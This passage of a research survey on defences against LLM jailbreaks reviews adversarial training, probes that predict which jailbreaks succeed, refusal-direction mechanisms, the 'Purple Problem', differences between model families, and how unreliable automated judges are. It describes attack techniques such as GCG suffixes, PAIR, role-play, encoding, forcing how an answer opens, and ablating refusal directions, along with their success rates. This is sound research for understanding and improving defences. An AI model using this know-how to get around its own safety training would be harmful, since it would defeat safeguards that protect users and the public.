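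Their attack inserted ten extra vectors into the planted instruction and adjusted them for five or ten gradient steps. This differs somewhat from CAT, which moves the tokens already in the prompt. They trained with the vectors in each of three positions and compared the results with training on fixed text attacks, using the same preference loss throughout. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. All figures are percentages.

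| Training attack | Steps | Attack success rate | MMLU-Pro | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 98.1 | 46.5 | 23.7 |
| Fixed text | – | 1.8 | 46.7 | 24.0 |
| Vectors at random positions | 5 | 7.0 | 45.3 | 18.3 |
| | 10 | 4.4 | 40.4 | 17.2 |
| Vectors between sentences | 5 | 3.3 | 45.2 | 18.4 |
| | 10 | 2.2 | 25.9 | 16.9 |
| Vectors at the end | 5 | 4.4 | 46.7 | 19.6 |
| | 10 | 2.2 | 38.9 | 17.0 |

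All six continuous versions let more attacks through than fixed text did and scored lower on AlpacaEval 2. Doubling the number of steps made the models more secure but lowered their MMLU-Pro scores by up to 19 points. In this task, the model must learn to answer the user's question completely, and strong perturbations may make that harder to learn than a single stock refusal.

The attack success rates come from fixed test attacks, which are the easiest case for a model trained on fixed text. When Chen and colleagues attacked that model adaptively, three methods succeeded between 84.6% and 95.1% of the time. They didn't try those attacks on the continuous versions, so those versions could have done better or worse. Training with the same loss on text attacks that a search had optimised against the current model lowered the adaptive rates to between 23.5% and 31.9%. Their full method, which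 adds a new loss to this search, took 18 hours on 16 H200 processors.

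## Why protection against one kind of prompt does not carry over to another

R2D2 stops nearly all GCG suffixes but far fewer PAIR prompts, and most wrappers also do better against computed suffixes than against fluent text. This may be because different jailbreaks act on different features inside the model, so a defence against one jailbreak does not affect the others. Researchers have tested this by studying the model's activations.

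### Predicting which jailbreaks will work

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and ran the resulting prompts on five open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The methods included role-plays, altered spelling, invented dialogues and GCG suffixes. The paper reports 10,800 prompts, which is 300 more than 35 × 300. The extra 300 may be the plain requests.

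The team labelled each prompt by whether it worked, using HarmBench's classifier as the judge, then trained probes to predict the label. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. These probes used only the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any of its answer. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

$$\hat y=\sigma(w\cdot x+w_0)$$

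where x is the vector of activations, w and w₀ are learned numbers, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. A linear probe can detect only features that lie along a single direction, w. The team also trained two kinds of non-linear probe, which can detect more complicated patterns. One was a network with a single hidden layer of eight units, and the other was a small transformer.

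Half of the prompts in the data had worked, so guessing whether a prompt had worked would be right 50% of the time. When the test prompts came from the same 35 methods as the training prompts, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on two Llama models and Ministral 8B, and at least 70% of the time on Gemma and Qwen.

To test probes on attacks they had not been trained on, Kirch and colleagues trained ten sets, each leaving out one of the ten most successful attack methods. Average accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70%. Few probes exceeded 80%, and many did worse than guessing. All three kinds of probe did consistently better on Ministral, which Kirch and colleagues describe as having no safety fine-tuning. Perhaps an attack on such a model has fewer safeguards to get around, so its success depends more on the request and less on the method.

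An earlier version of the study, with the same title, shows the drop more clearly. In it, Kirch, Field and Casper reported results for Gemma 7B alone, using activations from one layer and nine held-out methods. All figures are percentages.

| Probe | Accuracy on known methods | Average accuracy on held-out methods |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 93 | 64 |
| One hidden layer | 87 | 59 |

The non-linear probe did no better than the linear one on unfamiliar attacks, so the poor transfer isn't simply due to linear probes being too crude.

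#### What the drop means

Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt. If so, training a model to resist one attack would change how it responds to that attack's features, but attacks that use other features could still succeed. Attack success rates wouldn't reveal these differences because, as Xu and colleagues point out, two attacks with similar rates may exploit different weaknesses and need different defences.

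The scores below 50% support this conclusion. A probe that had learned nothing useful would be right about half the time. To do reliably worse, it must have learned a feature that accompanies success in the training attacks and failure in the new one. But some of the low scores could be due to chance. In the Gemma study, the GCG test had only 62 prompts, which gives a standard error of about six percentage points.

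Part of the drop may also have occurred because the probes learned to recognise the attack method and predict success from how often that method works. On Gemma, an attack using five invented dialogues succeeded 83% of the time, while 26 of the 35 methods succeeded 10% of the time or less. A classifier given only the method would be right about 78% of the time on the known methods, if the team sampled the failed prompts evenly. This shortcut doesn't help with a held-out method, because the team tested each one on equal numbers of successful and failed prompts.

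The linear probe scored 93%, well above the 78% possible with the shortcut alone, so it had learned more than the shortcut. But some of its fall to 64% could come from no longer being able to use the shortcut, even if the attacks work in similar ways. Balancing successes and failures within each attack method during training would remove this problem.

Kirch and colleagues also acknowledge that a universal feature might exist in a form their probes can't detect. They trained the probes to detect jailbreaks, whereas adversarial training teaches a model to refuse them, and it can transfer further than the probes did. CAT, for example, protected models against GCG without training on any GCG prompts. The study therefore helps explain why protection is uneven, but it doesn't establish how far any particular defence will transfer.

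### Accounts of why refusal fails

Researchers have proposed several explanations of how models refuse and why they sometimes don't. Most of these explanations do not cover defences, so the predictions in the table are inferences from them.

| Account | Input perturbation should work when | Adversarial training should protect against |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training covers less than the model can do | The changed prompt resembles requests the model learned to refuse | Prompts similar to the training attacks |
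| One internal direction carries refusal | The change restores the model's activation along that direction | Most attacks, if training makes that direction harder to suppress |
| Several independent directions carry refusal | The change restores enough of the directions that the attack suppressed | Attacks on the directions that training strengthened |
| The first few output tokens decide | The change tips the opening back to a refusal | Attacks that force a compliant opening |

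These explanations can overlap. For example, a model could have a refusal direction that mainly affects the first few tokens, and safety training could fail to make unfamiliar prompts activate it.

#### Safety training that covers too little

In 2023, Wei and colleagues found a good example of narrow protection when they tested attacks using 32 harmful requests adapted from developers' own safety tests. Evidence suggested that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and the results were consistent with this.

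| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play, most successful version | 75 | 0 |
| Role-play, two other versions | 53 and 50 | 0 and 9 |
| Request among many unrelated instructions | 44 | 47 |
| Encoded request and answer | 34 | 38 |
| Combination of several simple attacks | 69 | 84 |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100 | 100 |

Claude resisted role-play attacks almost completely but was about as vulnerable as GPT-4 to the other attacks. It also refused a harmless request made through the same role-plays, so it had probably learned to refuse the format rather than recognise harm within it. R2D2 may similarly have learned to refuse gibberish.

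The results for input perturbation also fit this account fairly well. Paraphrasing usually turns a GCG prompt back into a plain request, which the model may have learned to refuse, but a paraphrased role-play is still a role-play. The same difficulty arose in the audit of six wrappers.

Wei and colleagues argue that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. In their tests, GPT-3.5 usually couldn't interpret encoded requests, while GPT-4 could and sometimes answered them. A wrapper that uses a small model to rewrite or check prompts could miss a request that the larger target model can interpret. Making the target model larger doesn't solve this, because it may gain abilities that its safety training doesn't cover.

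Nobody has a separate measure of what safety training covers, so one can always explain a successful attack by saying that it fell outside that coverage. CAT protects against GCG even though its training contained no suffixes, which counts against a simple version of this account. Extending the account to say that perturbed embeddings cover suffixes in some deeper sense would leave it predicting very little in advance. Wei and colleagues also had no access to the inner workings of GPT-4 or Claude and describe their confirmation as indirect.

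#### One refusal direction or several

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues proposed that a single direction in a model's activations determines whether it refuses. The usual way to find such a direction is to subtract averages:

$$r=\bar x_{\text{harmful}}-\bar x_{\text{harmless}}$$

Here each x̄ is the average activation, at one layer and token position, over a set of requests. Adding r to the activations while the model answers makes it refuse harmless requests, and removing the part of the activations that lies along r makes it answer harmful ones.

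If every jailbreak worked by suppressing this direction, a linear probe trained on some jailbreaks should have worked on the others. The poor transfer is evidence against the simplest version of the idea but doesn't refute it, because the probes could have learned any feature that predicted success, including the attack method. A fairer test would measure the activation along r for each of the 35 methods and check whether it predicts success equally well for all of them.

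In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradients to search models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families for more directions that control refusal but have little effect on harmless answers. In every model, they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions that control refusal. Mixtures of these directions with no negative weights also control it, and the researchers call the region they form a cone. The effect became less reliable as they added dimensions, especially in the smaller models.

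Perpendicular directions can still be part of the same mechanism. When the team removed one direction, the model's activation along a perpendicular one also fell in later layers. They therefore set a stricter standard, under which removing either direction must leave the activation along the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions came close to this standard and still controlled refusal, although each new one tended to have a weaker effect. On Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these directions together produced more harmful answers than removing the difference-in-means direction alone.

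This supports the idea that a model has several partly separate ways of refusing, which would explain how a defence can strengthen one and leave an attacker free to suppress another. The team also tested whether prompts can affect these directions, since a direction that prompts can't affect wouldn't matter to a defender. Suffixes optimised to suppress one of the independent directions did suppress it, and they jailbroke the model 36% of the time. But because these suffixes were optimised to target that direction, the result doesn't show whether ordinary jailbreaks also suppress it.

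#### Different reasons for refusing, with a shared core

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated a separate refusal direction for each of 11 sets of prompts. Some sets contained dangerous requests, while others asked for something the model can't do or left out necessary information. On Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The directions therefore usually overlapped in part, but some pairs were close to perpendicular.

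Yet adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused. The choice of direction instead changed the style of the refusal, such as a safety warning or a statement that the request was unclear. The similarity in refusal rates means less at the strengths used for the paper's main results. On Gemma, every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and at least 93% of harmless ones, which leaves little room for differences. The team reports the same overall trade-off at weaker settings, although the directions for incomplete or impossible requests raised refusals more gradually.

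Removing directions gave different results. The table shows the share of previously refused harmful prompts, in per cent, that each model no longer refused.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the 11, lowest to highest | 0.9–73.5 | 14.1–39.1 | 0–14.1 |
| One calculated from a mixture of all 11 sets | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

Most of the individual directions had a limited effect across the whole test, while the mixed direction worked broadly. Mixing the sets probably averages out what is specific to each subject and leaves what the refusals have in common. The paper's text presents the individual directions as more effective, and reports that removing the main safety direction made refusals of dangerous requests collapse. This is hard to reconcile with the 1.8% for that direction on Gemma.

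Joad and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found a small core of features common to the different refusals and a longer list specific to certain subjects or styles. However, the 11 sets contain different kinds of request, not different kinds of jailbreak, so jailbreaks could still prevent refusals in different ways.

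Joad and colleagues mention work by Zhang and Sun (2026) that separates detecting harm from refusing. An encoded request might prevent detection, while a GCG suffix might block the refusal even though the model has detected the harm. The two attacks would then look different at the end of the prompt but have the same result, which would reconcile the shared core with the probe results.

If there is a shared core, adversarial training could strengthen it and protect against many attacks at once. It would probably also cause over-refusal, because adding a refusal direction affected both harmful and harmless requests. R2D2's refusals of harmless commands are consistent with this, although the wording alone may have caused them.

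#### The first few tokens

Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response, which is a good explanation for R2D2's uneven results. R2D2 trains the model to avoid the compliant openings that GCG tries to force. PAIR rewrites the request, and the model may treat the new version as acceptable and start answering it like any other, so training against forced openings should help less.

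The account also fits the results for random edits. If a GCG suffix makes a compliant opening only slightly more likely than a refusal, changing a few characters could easily make the refusal more likely again. The effect of a role-play prompt is less likely to depend on a few characters.

Wei and colleagues found other signs that how an answer opens matters. One attack asked GPT-4 to start its answer with an enthusiastic phrase and succeeded 22% of the time, but only 6% when they changed the phrase to "Hello!" This is modest evidence, because the test used 32 requests and successes fell from seven to two. Encoding the request alone succeeded 9% of the time and encoding the answer alone 6%, but encoding both succeeded 34% of the time. If encoding worked only because safety training hadn't covered encoded requests, the form of the answer shouldn't matter much. An encoded answer may help because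 its first tokens don't look like the start of either a refusal or a harmful answer.

This account describes where the decision shows up, but it doesn't explain why one story makes the model start answering and another doesn't, or why a feature that predicts success for some attacks fails to do so for others. The internal features of the prompt are more useful for answering those questions. Claude's resistance to role-play is also easier to explain by the content of its training than by the position of its refusals.

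### The Purple Problem

All these accounts concern how a model refuses what it has learned to treat as harmful, but a defence can also fail because its developers defined harm badly. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan separate definition (deciding which outputs are unacceptable) from enforcement (making the system avoid them).

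With real harms, it is often hard to tell which stage went wrong. If a model answers a chemistry question it should have refused, the training examples may have labelled similar questions as safe, or the labels may have been right and the prompt may have got around the training. The researchers removed this uncertainty by using an unambiguous rule that an output is unacceptable if it contains the word "purple".

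Researchers wrote 3,552 questions likely to produce answers containing the word "purple", with ChatGPT's help, and used 2,841 of them for training. They then used preference optimisation to train three seven-billion-parameter models to prefer answers without the word. Before training, 85% to 89% of the answers to the 285 test questions contained it. After training, none did, and the models still answered sensibly. For example, when asked what red and blue make, one model described a colour between the two.

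The team then tested these models with GCG suffixes and added four more defences. Adversarial training used ten suffixes, attached at random to half of the training questions. The other defences were paraphrasing by ChatGPT, a perplexity filter, and four example refusals placed before the question. "Llama" is a Llama 7B model trained to follow instructions. Each figure is the percentage of attacked questions for which the system produced the forbidden word.

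| Added defence | Llama, fixed suffixes | Vicuna, fixed suffixes | Llama 2, fixed suffixes | Llama, adaptive | Vicuna, adaptive | Llama 2, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9 | 96.5 | 100 | – | – | – |
| Adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 91.3 | 100 | 92.3 |
| Paraphrasing | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 89.8 | 62.5 | 82.1 |
| Perplexity filter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 93.3 | 75.8 |
| Refusal examples | 100 | 0 | 98.2 | 100 | 93.3 | 100 |

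The fixed suffixes came from attacks on the fine-tuned models before the team added the other defences. For the adaptive columns, the team designed or searched for each attack with the added defence in mind. None of the defences enforced the rule against these adaptive attacks. More generally, defences tested on fixed prompts have often done much worse against adaptive attackers.

#### What the experiment says about transfer

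Kim and colleagues connect the failures of fine-tuning to mismatched generalisation, meaning that the models learned the rule for ordinary questions but it didn't carry over to questions with suffixes. A larger training set didn't fix this. The failures can't come from a poor definition, because the training data labelled every answer correctly.

The protection from adversarial training carried over to ten suffixes that the models hadn't seen in training. Those suffixes came from the same kind of search against the same earlier model as the training suffixes. When the researchers searched again on the newly trained model, they found suffixes that worked. Protection can therefore fail to carry over even within one kind of attack, and a test on unseen prompts can miss this if the prompts come from the same source as the training attacks.

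The defence still slowed the attack on Llama, where the successful search took 2,300 steps, compared with 500 before adversarial training. R2D2 may not fail in the same way, because training on ten fixed suffixes is weaker than its continual search.

Avoiding a word is also different from refusing a dangerous request. "Purple" can come up in answers about flowers, hair or history, while requests for weapons have a subject that the model can learn to recognise. A rule against harmful answers might therefore be easier to enforce in some cases than a ban on a word. Kim and colleagues argue instead that defences unable to enforce a trivial rule are unlikely to enforce a complicated one. Their experiment gives good reason to doubt these defences, but it can't show how well they enforce rules about real harms.

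#### Perfect enforcement of a bad definition

Checking each answer and rejecting any that contains the word "purple" does enforce the purple rule. This works however the attacker changes the prompt, because the check depends only on the answer.

A filter for real harms needs a classifier, which depends on a definition of harm. Kim and colleagues tested such a filter on DecodingTrust, a benchmark that counts an answer as toxic when a particular classifier gives it a high score, and they used that same classifier as the filter. The share of toxic answers fell to zero for all five models tested, from between 32% and 92%, with no loss on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. The drop to zero was guaranteed, because the filter removed exactly the answers that the benchmark would have counted, so it doesn't show that the remaining answers were harmless.

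HarmBench's classifier worked much less well as a filter. It rejected 64.3% of one model's answers on SQuAD and lowered the model's score from 51.7% to 16.8%. The filter applied its definition perfectly, but the definition was wrong for ordinary reading questions. Kirch and colleagues used the same classifier to label their jailbreaks, but there it judged answers to harmful requests, the task it was designed for.

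The distinction helps classify some of the earlier failures. If a model refuses a plainly worded request but answers it when a GCG suffix is attached, the training has marked the request as unacceptable but enforcement has failed, and training on more suffixes might help. If the model also answers the plain request, as R2D2 did with almost half of HarmBench's contextual requests, the training may never have treated such requests as harmful, and more suffixes wouldn't correct that. Semantic jailbreaks can involve both problems. A professional pretext or fictional setting sometimes changes whether an answer is harmful, so developers first have to decide which answers the model should refuse.

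## Why the same defence works on one model and not on another

Most input defences rely on the target model to refuse, so the same change to a prompt can stop a jailbreak on one model and not on another. In the audit of six defences, attacks succeeded more often with SmoothLLM on Phi-4 but less often on Granite. Some reported differences between models also come from the judges that score the responses.

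### Model families and model size

For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attacks on 33 models. Success rates were similar within model families but very different between them. They did not consistently rise or fall with model size in the range from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows success rates in per cent on HarmBench's standard requests, with each family's models in order of size. A dash marks a test the team did not run.

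| Family (billions of parameters) | Plain request | GCG | PAIR | Handwritten templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat (7, 13, 70) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 34.5, 28, 36 | 7.5, 15, 7.5 | 0.1, 0.6, 0 |
| Qwen Chat (7, 14, 72) | 7, 9.5, 8.5 | 79.5, 83.5, – | 58, 51.5, 54.5 | 28.4, 31.5, 42.2 |
| Baichuan 2 (7, 13) | 14, 12.5 | 80.5, 87 | 38, 66 | 31.2, 36.7 |
| Vicuna (7, 13) | 21.5, 13.5 | 90, 87 | 65.5, 59 | 47.5, 46.9 |
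| Orca 2 (7, 13) | 41, 44 | 56, 58 | 69.5, 69 | 51.9, 54.1 |
| Koala (7, 13) | 49.5, 29.5 | 82.5, 83 | 63, 70.5 | 31.6, 39.8 |

The pattern has exceptions. PAIR worked far more often on the larger Baichuan model than on the smaller one, while the larger Koala model refused many more plain requests than the smaller one. Requests for copyrighted text also succeeded more often on the largest models, probably because small models can't reproduce the text. When asked plainly, the three Qwen models complied with 4%, 10% and 26% of these requests, from smallest to largest.

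The plain-request column shows the limit of what an input defence can achieve. If a wrapper removes every GCG suffix and passes on the bare request, the model answers at its plain-request rate. This would stop all otherwise successful attacks on Llama 2 7B, 91% on Qwen 7B, 76% on Vicuna 7B, 40% on Koala 7B and 27% on Orca 2 7B. The whole difference comes from the models, since the wrapper removes every suffix in each case.

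A newer Huawei study, *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026), supports this. It tested 32 open models from 13 families and concluded that training data, training methods and the ability to reason before answering matter more for safety than size. OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Google's Gemma 3 were the safest families. ByteDance's Seed-OSS, released in August 2025, did worse than Llama 3.1 8B, which was more than a year older.

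A model's family name is only a rough guide to its safety, because developers change their training between versions. Li and colleagues report a 40.2% lower attack success rate for a Mistral model from December 2025 than for an older Mistral 7B. Models that DeepSeek had further trained to imitate its R1 reasoning model were less safe than the original models. The overall ranking also reflects an unusually powerful attacker. For each set of requests, the team counted a model's worst result over several attacks, some of which write the beginning of the model's answer. Many users lack an interface that allows this.

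### Suffixes computed on another model

When Zou and colleagues published GCG, they reported that suffixes computed on some models also jailbroke others. If this were generally true, models would share the same weaknesses, and a defence against one model's suffixes might protect many. Meade, Patel and Reddy tested this on 13 open models in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025). They computed suffixes on the same groups of Vicuna and Guanaco models that Zou and colleagues had used, then measured how many percentage points each suffix added to the success rate on 25 harmful requests, using Llama Guard to judge success.

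The suffixes transferred to a few models, such as Koala 7B, but had almost no effect on the six whose developers had used preference optimisation for safety (two each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families). Suffixes computed on Llama 2 7B failed even on Llama 2 13B, and those computed on 13B failed on 7B. This is consistent with HarmBench, because two models can be about equally easy to break and still need different suffixes.

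#### The type of safety training

Meade and colleagues also attacked models directly and compared types of safety training. After 100 steps of GCG, attack success rates on models with only supervised fine-tuning were at least 40 percentage points higher than without a suffix. They did not increase on Llama 2 7B Chat or a Starling model, both trained with preference optimisation.

Several of the easily broken models started from the same base network as Llama 2 7B Chat, so pretraining can't explain why they were less resistant to adversarial suffixes. The researchers had trained one of them to imitate Llama 2 7B Chat's answers. It refused plain harmful requests about as reliably as the preference-optimised models, but it didn't acquire Llama 2 7B Chat's resistance to suffixes.

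The study's only controlled comparison doesn't show an advantage for preference optimisation, although the results above seem to favour it strongly. Meade and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on one dataset in both ways, and GCG broke the two versions equally fast. They suspect that the model or the dataset was too small. Alternatively, the amount and quality of safety data may matter more than the method, since human testers had also attacked Llama 2 extensively.

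Measuring an attack by how much it increases harmful answers can make a weak model look robust. In HarmBench, a Starling 7B model answered 65% of standard harmful requests without an attack and 89% with a GCG suffix. The increase is only 24 points, even though the model answered nearly all the requests with the suffix. This matters little for Llama 2, which refuses almost every plain request.

### When the judge changes the ranking

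In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) tested seven open models from five developers with 250 prompts each. The prompts included plain requests, role-plays, hypothetical scenarios, instructions to ignore the rules, and obfuscated text such as ciphers. A language model, Phi-4, labelled each answer harmful, partly harmful, a refusal or confused. A second judge counted any answer of 50 characters or more as a successful attack unless it contained a listed refusal phrase. The figures are attack success rates in per cent.

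| Model | Harmful or partly harmful | Harmful only | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 62.0 | 8.8 | 39.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.8 | 1.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.2 | 1.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26.0 | 2.0 | 18.4 |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.0 | 2.8 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.4 | 0.4 | 40.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.2 | 1.6 | 16.8 |

Llama 3.1 is the least safe of the seven by one measure, the second safest by another and the safest by the third. Much of this disagreement arises because the phrase list contained only straight apostrophes, so it missed at least 49 refusals in which Llama 3.1 had used curly ones. Correcting these errors alone would lower the model's rate from 40.8% to about 21%.

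The Phi-4 labels may be wrong too. Niloy and Rahaman haven't checked them properly against human labels, and a non-expert who did an early check found much less harm than Phi-4 did. Phi-4 was also given only the first 500 characters of each answer, and it judged its own answers as well as the other models'.

The study found no significant relationship between size and success rate (rank correlation −0.64, p = 0.12), but it covered only seven models, so this is weak evidence that size doesn't matter. HarmBench gives better evidence because it compares models of different sizes within the same family.

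#### The same paraphrase defence on two models

Niloy and Rahaman also tried defences on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, using 20 obfuscation and role-play prompts. Each model paraphrased the prompts for itself.

| Defence | Successes on Llama 3.1 | Successes on Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Paraphrase | 1 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Reminder to refuse harmful requests | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

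The reminder worked on both models, but the paraphrase seems to have worked only on Llama. The two extra successful attacks on Mistral are too few to show that paraphrasing did harm. The Llama result may be too favourable because the judge missed curly apostrophes, so some of the nine original "successes" could have been refusals. It is also unclear whether Mistral paraphrased badly or refused the paraphrases less often. Giving both models the same paraphrases would separate these explanations.

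#### How much judges disagree

Researchers have found similar problems with other judges. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares automatic judges with people's labels on 596 answers from HarmBench. At the error rates it reports, a dedicated classifier would flag about 117 answers as harmful for every 100 that people called harmful. The three language models used as judges caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers, and the strictest would flag only six or seven answers for every 100 that people called harmful.

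Judges' errors also vary with the model. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), many judges do little better than guessing on answers from some models. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published test in which a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Using ChatGPT as the judge reversed the order, with rates of 64% and 36%. When a defence seems to work on one model but not another, the judge may therefore account for part of the difference.

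### What could make models respond differently

Several features of models could cause real differences in how well input defences work. For most of these features, researchers have shown that models vary but haven't tested whether the variation explains the defences' results.

| Possible cause | What researchers have tested | Link to input defences |
|---|---|---|
| How near the model is to refusing | Models with equal refusal rates can differ in how likely harmful answers are | Conjecture |
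| What safety training covered | Models differ in which plain requests they refuse | Partly tested, with paraphrasing |
| Chance in pretraining | Changing only the training run changes which jailbreaks work | Conjecture |
| Tokeniser | Changing only the tokeniser changes accuracy on noisy text | Conjecture |
| Ability to read noisy text | Random edits reduce accuracy on harmless tasks by different amounts | Conjecture |

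#### How near a model is to refusing

A model can refuse a request firmly or only just. One way to express this is the refusal margin,

$$m=\log\frac{P(\text{refuse})}{P(\text{comply})}$$

If the model always either refuses or complies, the chance that it complies is 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is the margin. At a margin of zero, it complies half the time, and at a high margin it almost always refuses.

In an invented example, two models receive the same jailbreak, and Model A has a margin of 4 while Model B has a margin of 0.5. Random typos leave the story intact but damage some of the wording that makes the models refuse, which lowers both margins by 1. The last row applies SmoothLLM's vote to ten independent copies.

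| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin before the noise | 4 | 0.5 |
| Chance of complying | 1.8% | 37.8% |
| Margin after the noise | 3 | −0.5 |
| Chance of complying with one noisy copy | 4.7% | 62.2% |
| Chance that the vote returns a harmful answer | about 0% | 69% |

Lowering both margins by 1 raises a single copy's success rate by 3 percentage points on Model A and 24 on Model B. The vote then makes Model A safer than it was without a defence and Model B much less safe. If the noise raised both margins by 1 instead, a single copy would succeed 0.7% of the time on Model A and 18.2% on Model B. The same defence can therefore help or harm a model more when that model is near the boundary.

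Some evidence suggests that margins vary between models. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026), four models refused all 100 plain harmful requests when they always chose their most likely next token, but they differed in how much harmful text was among their other likely answers. With 18 jailbreak templates, the success rate was 100% for three of the models, but a score for how easily harmful answers could be reached was 0.78 for Mistral 7B and 0.91 for two Qwen models. Mistral was the most vulnerable model in Niloy and Rahaman's main results, so this score and the success rate can rank models differently.

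Researchers may be able to read the margin directly from the scores a model gives to refusing and complying words. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports a test of this on Llama 3.1 8B with 60 prompts. The margin ranked a successful attack above a failed one at least 96% of the time, even with a list of only five words. The result is preliminary because few of the attacks succeeded.

A single model's margin also varies from request to request. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 fully complied with only about 3.5% of reworded harmful prompts, but often refused some versions of a request and not others. Neither model gave partial or full help with any version of a request for working malware. Noise should have little effect on refusals that hold across all versions of a request, and more effect on those that change with the wording.

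The surrounding context can also matter. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports an experiment that kept the attack fixed and varied harmless context. The attack success rate correlated at 0.94 with the position of the model's activations along a direction found by a probe trained to separate successful from failed jailbreaks. Some correlation is unsurprising given that training, and the researchers don't claim that the direction causes the change. None of these studies measured margins and then tested whether they predict the effect of a wrapper.

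#### What safety training covered

Jain and colleagues' paraphrasing test is the most direct evidence that safety training affects how well an input defence works. Paraphrasing prompts protected Vicuna but barely helped Alpaca, which rarely refuses harmful requests even without a jailbreak.

Models also differ in which subjects they are most vulnerable on. In HarmBench, attacks on Llama 2 and GPT models succeeded most often on misinformation, while attacks on Baichuan 2 and Starling succeeded most often on chemical and biological weapons or drugs. A wrapper that restores the plain request could therefore protect one model on a subject and leave another exposed. Mazeika and colleagues attribute such differences to training, but they didn't test this by changing only the safety data.

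#### Chance differences between training runs

Even models trained the same way can be vulnerable to different jailbreaks. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared 150 models with one billion parameters each. They took 75 base models, three pretrained on each of 25 data collections, and ran the same safety training twice from each one. Base models pretrained on the same collection differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. The researchers sampled 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and measured how often it failed to refuse each prompt. They then correlated these rates across prompts for each pair of models.

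| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 |

Changing the run mattered far more than also changing the data. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs that shared a run, but in only 27% of pairs that shared just the data. Chang and colleagues found nearly the same gap with different safety data, and human labels on four of the models also showed a gap.

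This concerns which prompts work, whereas how often jailbreaks work overall depended more on the data. The data accounted for 49% of the variation between models, though the uncertainty is wide (12% to 70%). That is compatible with HarmBench's finding that average success rates are similar within model families.

A correlation of 0.811 is still high. The prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on another model from a different run on the same data. All the models were small, and the main measure was whether a model refused, rather than whether its answer was harmful. But a defence tuned on one version of a model may need retesting after the developer pretrains the next version, even if the data hardly change.

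#### Tokenisers and noisy text

The tokeniser determines how a typo changes the model's input. With one tokeniser, a changed letter might split a familiar word into three rare tokens. A model that processes text byte by byte would receive one wrong byte, with the rest of the word unchanged. The same SmoothLLM character edits could therefore disturb the two models by different amounts.

*TokSuite* (2025) compares 14 models that are identical except for their tokenisers, and finds that the tokeniser affects how robust a model is to noise. Models that process text as bytes were more robust in several languages, and one English-only tokeniser did better on some changes to the input than larger multilingual ones. The tests covered ordinary tasks, so they don't show whether tokenisers affect refusals.

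A model that reads noisy text well may recognise a harmful request despite the typos and refuse it, but it may also follow a damaged role-play that would confuse another model. A poor reader of noisy text may miss both the harmful request and the role-play. One could test this by giving the TokSuite models the same safety training, then measuring how random edits change their refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts.

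### Three frontier models

The differences persist among much stronger models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests. Franco leads the AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, which also developed the attack software. He or she accessed the models through a hosted service and added none of the defences described in earlier sections. The figures are success rates in per cent.

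| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static obfuscation | 0.17 | 0.04 | Not tested |
| PAP, one persuasive rewrite | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
| TAP, repeated rewriting | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |
| PAP and TAP together | 5.76 | 2.72 | 8.19 |

Static obfuscation, which applies fixed changes such as ciphers or templates, almost never worked on the two larger commercial models it was tested on. In Niloy and Rahaman's test of small open models, 7.1% of answers to obfuscated prompts were judged fully harmful. These tests used different judges and prompts, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but an attack that still works on small models can be nearly useless against larger commercial ones.

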